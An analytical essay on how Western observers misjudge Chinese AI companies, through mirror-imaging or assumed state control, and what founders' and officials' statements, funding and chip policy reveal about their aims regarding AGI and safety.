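# Mirror-imaging and blanket state-control assumptions about Chinese AI companies

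## Two opposite errors about Chinese AI companies and how to test them

Foreign observers of Chinese artificial intelligence companies tend to misjudge their motives in one of two ways. The first is mirror-imaging, which means assuming that another actor thinks and wants what the analyst would in its place. An analyst who makes this mistake gives Chinese developers the motives of American laboratories, such as a venture-funded race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, here meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at human level or above). Another such motive is the influence of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good by evidence and reasoning, and part of which funds work on catastrophic AI risk. The opposite mistake is to assume central direction, which means reading separate actions by many actors in a country as parts of one plan from the top. On that reading,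 every Chinese firm is an arm of the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the central and local government bodies it leads.

Both mistakes affect how people judge whether a company that publishes a model, cuts a price or switches chips is acting on state direction or in its own commercial interest.

Examples of both errors appeared within eight days in January 2025. On 21 January, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War." According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a code on the page led to a letter about China's surging AI capabilities, with a five-point plan for winning. Wang and other Silicon Valley executives had argued for years that the two countries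 were in a race. But a warning about China's capabilities doesn't show what the Chinese side is trying to achieve. Two parties are racing only if they have the same goal, and anyone who takes that for granted is assuming that the Chinese side wants what the American side wants. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) rejected the story of a race to AGI as powerful but misleading.

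On 28 January 2025, the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia ran a report on DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose app had just overtaken ChatGPT in the download charts. In *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing*, Yam and Ha (2025) noted that authorities in Zhejiang province had listed High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, as a National High-tech Enterprise in December 2023. Firms with that status get tax preferences and research subsidies. Yam and Ha inferred from the listing that DeepSeek's rise had the support of the Chinese government "at the highest level". A provincial listing is weak evidence for that, especially since it belonged to DeepSeek's backer. However, they claimed only support and close ties, not command. They also cited a meeting on 20 January at which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave Premier Li Qiang his comments on a draft government report.

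### Why analysts mirror-image

The term "mirror-imaging" comes from intelligence work. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles Heuer wrote for internal use at the CIA between 1978 and 1986, describes it as a way of filling gaps in knowledge. An analyst who does not know how the other side sees its situation assumes that it will do what the United States would do. In one case from 1977, American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many officials, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because they judged, from an American point of view, that South Africa had no enemy on whom it could usefully drop a bomb. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the US failure to foresee India's 1998 nuclear tests, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

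Heuer accepts that analysts sometimes have nothing better to go on than mirror-imaging, but he advises them never to put much confidence in the result.

The political scientist Robert Jervis had described something close to this three decades earlier, in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968). He suggested that people find it hard to see that issues important to them are unimportant to someone else. A statesman may know who is on the opposing team and still miss that the other player "is playing an entirely different game".

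Knowledge of Chinese AI companies has wide gaps, which are easy to fill with the aims of American lab heads, who explain them constantly and in English. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports losing count of the clever people around the industry who told him they were not China experts and then defended American AI strategy by citing China.

Mirror-imaging can produce beliefs that are partly right. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog that he kept working on systems that would soon outdo him because rival companies would build them anyway. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates his conclusion as having "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too", which an engineer in San Francisco could also have written. Mirror-imaging is still an error because the observer forms the belief without any evidence about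 the Chinese company.

### Why analysts see a single plan

Jervis's ninth hypothesis was that actors see the behaviour of others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. He developed the point in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), writing that people are slow to notice accidents, coincidences and unintended consequences, and see plans and conspiracies instead. Heuer quotes the book in a chapter on cause and effect, which the CIA's *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999) reproduces.

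Jervis attributes this mostly to what outsiders can see. They see the finished policy but miss the internal bargaining, the misunderstandings and the subordinates who ignored their instructions. So they construct a rational explanation for the policy, even though they know that no such explanation would fit their own government. People also make this mistake about groups in their own country. Jervis cites research on labour disputes in which each side tended to believe, wrongly, that a distant headquarters controlled the other, and a study of the US House of Representatives in which Democrats and Republicans each thought the other party was more disciplined.

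Heuer adds that analysts of foreign affairs usually have only one case and little evidence, and judge an account by whether it is coherent. Mistakes and confusion rarely make a coherent story, and the documents that would show them tend to surface decades later. As a result, he says, analysts draw large conclusions from the acts of officials who may have been acting on their own. They also mistake inconsistency for cunning when it comes from weak leadership or a dispute between departments.

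The Chinese government has published its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, which makes the assumption of state control even more tempting. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, says this aim comes up in practically every congressional briefing on the subject. But the plan's existence doesn't show that a given company did a given thing because of it, and Lin's own subject is how brutally the companies compete with one another.

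One analyst can easily hold both beliefs at once, because mirror-imaging concerns goals and central direction concerns who gives the orders. Together they describe a single actor named China that wants what Silicon Valley wants and uses its companies to get it. Days after DeepSeek's release, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). The Soviet state built and launched Sputnik, in a contest that both governments understood in much the same way. Someone who applies the comparison to DeepSeek, a start-up owned by a hedge-fund manager, makes both assumptions, probably without noticing.

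### The companies

Ten developers come up again and again. Five are young firms that do little besides AI.

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, dates from 2023. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his money in computer-driven investing. The company publishes its models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.
- Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models and chatbot.
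- Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. It earns most of its revenue by installing AI on the premises of business customers.
- MiniMax, in Shanghai, earns most of its revenue outside China, from developers who pay to use its models over the internet.
- StepFun, also in Shanghai, builds models that handle images and sound as well as text. A former Microsoft research executive, Jiang Daxin, founded it in 2023.

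The other five are large companies with older businesses.

- Alibaba runs online shops and a cloud service, and publishes the Qwen family of open-weight models.
- ByteDance, the creator of TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao and keeps the model behind it closed.
- Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat and develops the Hunyuan models.
- Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and makes the Ernie models.
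- Huawei makes telecoms equipment and the Ascend chips that are China's main substitute for those of the American firm Nvidia.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay that uses data up to April 2026, Graylin puts the on-premises share of Z.ai's revenue at over 60 per cent and the foreign share of MiniMax's at roughly 70 per cent. He also credits Doubao with more than 100 million daily users and Qwen with over 700 million downloads. He argues that Washington sees a "state-directed monolith" when the laboratories are actually competing with one another to survive. The variety in how these firms earn their money is decent evidence for his view, because a company that depends on foreign developers has different customers to please from one that depends on domestic office installations.

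Graylin concedes that Huawei has a clear association with the state, and that the state can still direct the other firms when it thinks critical national interests are at stake. He has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, which gives him knowledge that most people in the Washington debate lack, but may also give him a slant. Heuer recalls that during the Sino-Soviet border clashes of 1969, the CIA's Soviet specialists thought the Chinese were being provocative, while its China specialists blamed the Russians.

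### A state with many parts

"The state" is a simplification. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, oversees public generative AI services, while other central bodies handle industry, science and economic planning. A regulator charged with keeping chatbots within political limits may want different things from a company than a ministry charged with getting AI into factories. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes how provincial and city governments compete to attract talent and to invest in favoured sectors. A company that several cities want to attract has some bargaining power with all of them.

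Jervis describes how the American and German governments tried to settle a dispute over Samoa in the late 1880s while their agents on the islands kept provoking each other. Each government assumed that its own agents were following orders and that the other side's agents were expressing official policy. Treating a Zhejiang listing as evidence of policy at the highest level in Beijing makes a similar inference. Provincial officials have their own reasons to certify local firms, and the listing would look the same even if nobody in the central leadership had heard of High-Flyer.

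Some scholars place China's economy between total state control and a free market. The political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai, for example, call it party-state capitalism. They argue that under Xi Jinping the Party's political security has become a higher policy priority than economic growth, and that the Party now influences private firms through Party organisations inside them, state shareholdings and demands for political loyalty. In their view, the distinction between state and private companies has blurred but still exists.

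Yu starts from an official slogan, that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The stage is the energy, data centres, chips, trained people and platforms that the state helps to plan before inviting firms to compete on them. For example, a national project launched in 2022 aims to move computing work from the crowded east to western provinces with cheap land and electricity. Yu calls this arrangement "managed pluralism", in which many firms compete on a stage that the state both builds and governs. The slogan is the government's description of itself and deserves some suspicion, but the data centres and power lines Yu describes exist whether or not it is accurate.

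The two accounts overlap a good deal but differ in emphasis, and the difference matters most when the Party's wishes conflict with a company's profits. Under party-state capitalism, we would expect political loyalty to win inside the firm, while managed pluralism leaves the firm more room to act independently within the limits the Party sets.

### Direction, constraint, support and ordinary business

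Much of the confusion comes from using "state control" for several different relations between officials and a company. They leave different traces.

| Relation | What it means | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| State direction | Officials decide what the company does, and it complies whether or not this serves its interest | Costly steps with no business reason, soon after an official instruction; firms with quite different businesses making the same move together |
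| State constraint | Officials limit what the company may do but leave it to choose within the limits | Firms avoiding the same things and differing in everything else; firms lobbying against a limit or looking for ways round it |
| State support | Officials give the company public money, computing power, contracts or tax relief, with or without conditions | Money going to firms that meet published criteria; firms doing sooner or more cheaply what they wanted to do anyway |
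| Ordinary commercial behaviour | The company does what it expects to bring profit, growth or survival | Strategies that differ with the business and change with prices, rivals and customers |

A company can be in all four situations in the same month, so the useful unit is the single decision, not the firm.

Chip policy shows how constraint, support and direction can overlap. Graylin writes that after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, the Chinese government made its companies seek approval before buying them, and that remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested Nvidia had so far sold none. This constraint is evidence against treating the state and companies as a single actor, because officials do not need to stop companies from buying chips they do not want. Yu describes how procurement rules, tax breaks and informal guidance also steer state-linked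 data centres away from Nvidia and guarantee some demand for domestic chips. This supports Huawei, but it constrains, and to some extent directs, data-centre managers who would prefer Nvidia.

Graylin also mentions a government push for leading laboratories to adapt their models to domestic chips before release, which comes closest to state direction. But a laboratory that cannot rely on getting Nvidia chips has its own reasons to make its models run on Huawei hardware, so the adaptation alone does not show whether the government or the laboratory made the decision.

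### Which evidence can tell the explanations apart

Heuer's remedy for both errors is a procedure he calls the analysis of competing hypotheses, which he describes in a book chapter of the same name. The analyst first lists the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who see things differently, and then the significant evidence for and against each. The analyst next draws a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and works across each row, judging how well that piece of evidence fits every hypothesis, not just the favourite. After removing evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well, the analyst reads down the columns and tries to rule hypotheses out. The analyst favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it. Finally, the analyst checks how much the conclusion depends on one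 or two pieces of evidence, reports how likely the other explanations still are, and says in advance what future events would change the conclusion.

The grid shows whether evidence is diagnostic, meaning much more likely under one explanation than under its rivals. Heuer's example is a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have. Jervis gives an example from 1940, when the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to break out into the Atlantic and took their course as confirmation, but the ships would have taken the same course to invade Norway, which they then did.

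People do not instinctively look for diagnostic evidence. In an experiment by the psychologist P. C. Wason, which Heuer recounts, subjects saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them by proposing their own sequences. Most subjects proposed sequences that fitted their first guess. The rule was any three ascending numbers, and only 6 of the 29 subjects got it right the first time they announced an answer.

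Dhami et al. (2019) describe Heuer's procedure as a guard against this habit, known as confirmation bias. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025) criticizes Heuer for focusing on psychology and neglecting the logic of analysis, which does not depend on anyone's brain. Basic probability supplies some of that logic, and Heuer himself suggests asking, for each cell in the grid, how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

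Take two hypotheses about DeepSeek's decision to publish its models. Under one, officials directed it. Under the other, the company chose it for business reasons. Divide the probability of some observation under direction by its probability under commercial choice, and the result is the likelihood ratio. The updating rule is then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an analyst begins by giving state direction a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 0.25 (1 to 4), and then learns that High-Flyer is certified as a National High-tech Enterprise. Hundreds of thousands of Chinese firms have this status, so it does not single out the few that Beijing runs. Its weight as evidence, however, depends on how often comparable technology firms would hold the certificate under each hypothesis, not on the total number of holders. A firm with a research budget has every reason to apply for the tax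 cut the certificate brings, whoever makes its decisions. If 95 per cent would hold it under state direction and 90 per cent under commercial choice, the likelihood ratio is 1.06. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.26, and the probability rises from 20 to 21 per cent. An analyst who began at 70 per cent would end at 71.

The table compares this with observations that would be more informative. All the probabilities are illustrative rather than measured, and readers can substitute their own.

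| Observation | Probability if officials directed the decision | Probability if the company chose commercially | Likelihood ratio | A 20% belief in direction becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner holds a high-tech certificate | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 21% |
| A leaked official instruction to publish, which the company obeyed at a clear loss | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 79% |
| No such leak | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 15% |
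| The company published against officials' stated wishes and suffered no penalty | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 3% |

A leaked instruction is strong evidence of state direction because, although such a leak would be unlikely even if the direction were real, it would be much rarer if it were not. The absence of a leak is only weak evidence against direction, since most instructions would stay secret anyway. Heuer makes this point about India in 1998, when American agencies had reported no indication of a coming nuclear test. He advises analysts to ask whether evidence would be visible if something were true before writing that there is no evidence of it.

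The certificate proves state support, because it brings tax relief, and Yam and Ha were right about that much. But it is very weak evidence of state direction, and adding similar facts helps less than it seems to. On the numbers above, an analyst would need 26 independent facts, each as strong as the certificate, to get from 20 per cent to an even chance. The tax preference and eligibility for research subsidies both follow from the certificate, so an analyst who multiplies all three into the odds counts one provincial listing three times.

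## What Chinese developers and officials say they are trying to build

Mirror-imaging leads observers to believe that Chinese AI companies are racing American laboratories to AGI and that effective altruism influences them. Founders' and officials' statements about their own aims are the easiest evidence to gather for testing both beliefs. The statements of each group need to be considered separately, because a founder can want AGI while the government that approves his chatbot wants AI to improve manufacturing.

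### Where the story of a race came from

Transformer traces the American story to 2017, when China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The people who have since repeated the story wanted Washington to do quite different things.

| Who | What they said | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2017 | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | The billions of dollars in government funding he said OpenAI needed |
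| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, 2018 | Limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead | Lighter regulation after a privacy scandal |
| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI | China was outspending the United States on AI, and the country quickest to put it into war-fighting would win | Defence contracts, including one worth $249 million in 2022 |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 2024 | Allied countries should scale up AI fast and keep key chips from their rivals | Controls that would also hold back Chinese competitors |
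| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, 2024 | The survival of the free world was at stake in the contest for AGI | Clients for his new hedge fund, which came to manage over $1.5 billion |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, 2024 | A Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead | No compulsory tests for AI companies |

Amodei's supposed gain is only an inference from the policy he favours, and Zhang takes his convictions to be sincere.

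The story became policy under President Biden. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, key members of his administration grew worried that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would keep a lasting advantage. Anyone who believes this, and assumes that Beijing does too, has a good reason to cut off China's chips. President Trump's advisers were less sure, and people in Washington kept talking about a race after they had stopped agreeing on its goal. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology.

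An official who dealt with Altman's claim in 2017 later concluded that it was just a sales pitch. But a claim can be true even if the speaker profits from it, and critics of the race story have interests too. Nvidia, which argues against export controls, wants to sell chips to China. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. It also funded two of the think tanks that seem to have shaped Biden's chip policy, so its money has gone to people on both sides of the argument.

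### What officials have said about AGI

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, makes one of the fullest arguments that Beijing is not racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026) found one passing mention of AGI in the 2017 plan, in a line about mathematical models. He found no direct mention in the AI+ initiative, the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy. By his account, Xi Jinping also didn't mention AGI at a special Politburo session on AI in 2025. Chan thinks officials see AI as something like electricity or the internet, which no country won.

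Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts the $650 billion that four American companies plan to spend on AI in 2026 with Chinese work on efficiency, adoption and physical products such as cars and robots. Transformer attributes sentences from that piece to Chan, so the piece and his essay should count as one source. The Wire China also describes long-term development goals as central to Beijing's strategy.

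In spring 2023 the Politburo called for the development of 通用人工智能, a Chinese term that can mean AGI or merely "general-purpose AI". The newsletter ChinaTalk discussed this ambiguity in early 2025 in *An anon asks the question*, a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The sceptic replies that a *People's Daily* article published soon after the Politburo's call explained the term as the opposite of specialised AI. Chan reads the article the same way. However, the passage he translates also equates general AI with "strong AI" and describes it as generalising and drawing inferences as a human does. That is fairly close to what many Americans mean by AGI, so the article is weaker evidence than the sceptic supposes.

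Funding plans give some support to those who doubt that Chinese officials are making a serious push for AGI. When the industry ministry made AGI a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, it described projects that would set up data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025. American companies were building clusters of about 100,000 chips. The Bank of China's programme of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years, which others cite as evidence of such a push, was meant for the whole AI industry and for uses in robotics, new materials and low-flying aircraft.

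The two also disagree about why nobody in China had built a cluster as large as the American ones. The believer blames export controls. The sceptic says that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but spread them across small sites that often stood idle. ChinaTalk judged the sceptic's case stronger, especially on government policy, while granting that some founders did aspire to AGI.

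Official wording changed in March 2026, a month after Chan's essay, when the government said in its 15th Five-Year Plan that it would explore pathways towards AGI and listed "general-purpose large models" separately. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that this makes the old translation hard to defend. Qian also notes that the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". ChinaTalk defines AGI-pilled people as those who expect AI to surpass humans at essentially all thinking tasks within years rather than decades, and who think this justifies huge investment.

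A government could hide its aims, so Chan also looks at actions. A government racing to build AGI would import as many Nvidia chips as it could get, combine private data centres into one system, and stop companies from publishing their best models. He saw none of these actions in February 2026.

The limits on chip imports are the best of the three signs, because anyone who expects AGI soon has much to lose by holding back its main ingredient. But the limits would also make sense for a government that expected a contest of ten or fifteen years and wanted its own chip industry by then, so they are stronger evidence against a sprint to AGI than against a long-term aim. The evidence from open models has weakened since Chan wrote. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Xi again praised open source at the World AI Conference in July, and laboratory leaders said the government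 was not pressing them to close their models. But there were public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced models.

Local governments and state-backed institutes use the term more freely. Beijing and Chongqing both have institutes with "general AI" in their names. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, presents the city's AGI initiatives as part of "China's march to general AI". Wuhan has some 2,000 research and high-tech enterprises, and its computing networks were due to reach 30 exaflops (30 billion billion operations a second) in 2025.

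CSET argues that exposing AI to real-world problems helps make it general. Chan treats official enthusiasm for applications as a sign that Beijing is not aiming at AGI, but officials who expect to reach AGI through applications would show the same enthusiasm. If some officials do expect this, the AI+ initiative is poor evidence for either side. Import limits and scattered data centres are still useful evidence, because they would be odd in any crash programme.

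### What the founders have said

Company leaders talk about AGI far more than officials do. Most of these statements come from collections by Chan and ChinaTalk, and Ren's statement comes from Qian.

| Company | Leader | Position |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | "Our destination is AGI" (2024) |
| Zhipu | Zhang Peng | The company's original goal was to explore what AGI is, and not simply to make money |
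| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin | AGI is the only thing worth doing in the next ten years |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | The road to AGI resembles the Long March |
| Alibaba | Eddie Wu | AGI is a certainty and superintelligence will follow (2025) |
| Baidu | Robin Li | Today's best AI is far from AGI, and nobody yet knows how to get there |
| Huawei | Ren Zhengfei | China is using AI for practical problems of development, while Americans pursue AGI |

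The enthusiasts mostly run start-ups, which need investors to expect large future returns, while the two doubters run older companies with other things to sell.

Wu is the exception, and his reasons are openly commercial. In February 2025 he called AGI Alibaba's ultimate goal and defined it as AI that can do over 80 per cent of what humans can do. He said wages make up about half of the world's output, so AGI would create the world's largest industry. Alibaba had just promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Later that year Wu gave a talk on going beyond AGI to systems that improve themselves. He may well believe all of this, but Alibaba also sells cloud computing, and customers who expect superintelligence will want a lot of it.

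Liang has been the most insistent about AGI. In May 2026, while DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time, he held an online meeting with investors. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who said that Liang kept returning to AGI and had no interest in anything that would not make the models more intelligent.

A transcript of the meeting leaked in July. Feng (2026) noted in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. An institution that invested in DeepSeek vouched for it to China's *National Business Daily* (Li and Wen, 2026, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*). Jiang's account appeared a month before the leak and agrees with the transcript, so the gist is probably right.

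In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek works only on the main path to AGI. He describes consumer and business products as by-products, says he won't make video generators, and considers a full turn to commerce very distant. He calls this restraint and says it improves the odds of reaching AGI. In Tencent Tech's version of his remarks, *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, he has no doubt that AGI will be hugely valuable, so he would rather increase his chance of building it than his share of the proceeds. This could be idealism or a very patient commercial bet, and Liang doesn't seem to distinguish between them.

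Liang is not typical of the other founders, however. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes him as unusual among China's technology elite. The writer Afra Wang heard a similar view in 2025 from H, an engineer who leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies. In the interview, *Topology of "China AI"*, Wang suggested that few people in China really believe in AGI, in the sense of superintelligence, and that founders probably use the term because it brings prestige and government subsidies. H agreed completely and could name only Liang as a true believer. He pointed to DeepSeek's engineering, which he said follows from Liang's conviction that AGI must be "sparse", using only a small part of the network at a time, as the brain does.

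H is one anonymous man who works for a competitor. Still, a founder who believed in AGI and a founder who wanted a subsidy would both say they were building it, so we can't tell from most of the statements in the table which kind of founder is speaking. And if talk of AGI does bring in subsidies, some officials must like to hear it, which is evidence against the idea that the government has no interest in the subject.

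A company can also want AGI without racing to build it first. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, told a conference at Tsinghua University in early 2026 that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical path once someone has proved it. On that view, a team loses little by coming second. Liang does want to catch up, and talks of narrowing the gap with American models to six months and then three, using a fraction of the computing power. But he also says that history will discard anyone who tries to keep AI's benefits to themselves.

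Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who wrote about joining an arms race, is closer to the American view. In Zhang's translation, he says that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Amodei has a similar fear about China controlling the most advanced AI.

### A different idea of how to get there

Even people who sincerely want AGI may have different systems in mind. Qian describes the leading theory in American laboratories as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that is good at programming and research helps build its successor, which then does the same. Many Chinese researchers instead expect AI to improve itself by interacting with the physical world. Zhang Peng of Zhipu describes building a brain that can handle language and images, then giving it hands and feet. The system acts, learns from the result,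 and immediately modifies its own model.

World models and embodied AI matter more in this vision than in the American one. A world model is a program that predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action. Embodied AI means robots and other machines that act in those surroundings and collect data. Wu argues that text can't be enough, because even a vast store of it contains only what people have already expressed. Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University also consider embodiment crucial. This cycle of prediction, physical action and data collection would take much longer than one run in software, and Chinese executives rarely give the short timelines that American ones do.

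Qian suspects that circumstances helped shape the theory. Chinese companies are short of chips and have plenty of factories, so a theory of intelligence that requires fewer chips and more robots is convenient for them. The American theory suits companies with plenty of chips and few factories.

Qian also thinks the idea spread from scientists to officials. Zheng Nanning, a professor who defines AGI as machines able to perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a meeting chaired by Xi in April 2025. The Five-Year Plan's list of promising fields, which includes embodied AI, resembles what scientists had already been saying. If Qian is right, similar language from officials and researchers is weak evidence of state direction, because the officials may have picked it up from the researchers.

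Liang's remarks complicate this account. According to the summary in Phoenix's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), he describes AGI as a staircase. The step for 2025 was chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, and the step for 2026 is agents. After that come models that keep learning on the job, then AI that helps develop better AI, and only then robots. He says world models have little to do with the upper limit of intelligence. Apart from its slower pace, this sequence is close to Silicon Valley's, and Qian had already noted that DeepSeek showed no clear interest in embodiment. An American who assumed, without much reason, that DeepSeek's plan looked like OpenAI's would have been roughly right.

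Other laboratories may be doing similar work without calling it recursive self-improvement. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its newly committed code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that had found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. By Qian's account, neither used the term, and neither had much reason to, since any software company wants faster programming. The argument that there is no race is therefore weaker where it relies on counting how often documents mention AGI.

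### Effective altruism

No politician, journalist or researcher appears to be on record as saying that effective altruism influences a Chinese AI laboratory.

Americans do make the accusation against one another. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), an article in *The Stanford Review*, alleged a premeditated effort by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win public support for slowing AI down. When such arguments involve China, they usually present it as the source of the influence. After Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, the head of a Meta-funded lobby group said Sanders was walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

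An analyst could still assume the influence without saying so, for instance by expecting every leading laboratory to employ people who think about AI risk as Anthropic's staff do. Influence of that kind should show in a company's funding and staff, as it did in the United States, where Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and the foundation's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.

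Nothing similar is on record in China. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026) names Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a national AI fund among DeepSeek's outside investors. ChinaTalk lists Alibaba, Tencent and state-led funds as backers of Zhipu, and Alibaba as a backer of Moonshot.

The evidence about staff is thinner, and some of it shows contact with American ideas. H spends hours on LessWrong, a forum where people in and around effective altruism have long discussed AI risk, but he says he goes there for technical arguments about how models work. ChinaTalk's *Inside China’s Giant AGI Wiki* found that a large Chinese community site overwhelmingly cites Silicon Valley, but the top names in the site's ranking of AI leaders were the businessmen Satya Nadella, Jensen Huang, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman.

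An older forum post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, says that the effective-altruist and rationalist forums in China are made up mostly of expatriates and people living abroad, who repeat or translate Western ideas. This is one person's impression, and so is Zhang's story about a Chinese man with a long career around AI. He was baffled when she explained how Amodei gets from his belief in democracy to export controls, and assumed there had to be something more behind it. Zhang writes that analysts in Beijing explain American behaviour from balance sheets and polls and tend to miss the convictions behind it, which is also a form of mirror-imaging.

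Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance, is the nearest thing to a bridge. SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a conference biography of Concordia's founder, lists him as a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Qian also held a fellowship. The centre is a British research group that began at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an early home of research on existential risk. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a Concordia delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters on international cooperation.

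*China-related AI safety and governance*, by the effective altruism careers organisation 80,000 Hours, encourages people to work in this area. All this shows that the movement is interested in China and knows people there. Evidence that it influenced a developer would be something like a delayed release or a new safety team that could be traced to those people, and no such case is on record.

### Safety without effective altruists

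Concluding that nobody in Chinese AI cares about safety would be another mirror-imaging mistake, because it assumes that people everywhere must come to worry about AI the way people in California did.

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes three prominent scientists who have often spoken about the dangers: Huang Tiejun, who heads a state-backed laboratory in Beijing; Zhou Bowen, who heads one in Shanghai; and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua. Qian's examples of people who want to build AGI include Zhou and Zhang Bo, so in China, as elsewhere, some people who want to build AGI also worry about its risks.

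Company practice is harder to see. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, has said his company researches "superalignment", a term he borrowed from OpenAI for ways of keeping AI under control once it is more capable than people. In May 2024 Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks and to stop developing a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. In July 2025 Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Zhou runs, published their own framework for managing such risks. Signing a commitment or publishing a framework shows intention at most, and a company might sign mainly to look respectable to foreign customers.

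Concordia also counted 57 papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities, so the rise is better evidence about academics than about the companies.

The government's reasons are mixed too. In 2025 China set up the AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that officials probably backed it mostly because they wanted to take part in global discussions, and that economic growth remained the leaders' immediate priority. Companies do still face some government pressure. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for rules and a licence before it could offer it to the general public.

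### How far to trust what people say

Many of these statements come from people who were raising money. Zhang Peng described his loop of brain, hands and feet shortly before Zhipu sold shares to the public. Liang's statements are more credible because he said much the same when he had no outside investors to please. *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (Yao Yun, 2026) compares the leaked transcript with interviews from 2023 and 2024. In 2023 Liang said that he bought computing power mainly out of curiosity and that a business case for basic research might not exist. Yao also notes that Liang's manner is now so familiar that readers recognised him in the document without having heard the recording. A forger could have imitated that manner, so the investor's confirmation should carry more weight than the style.

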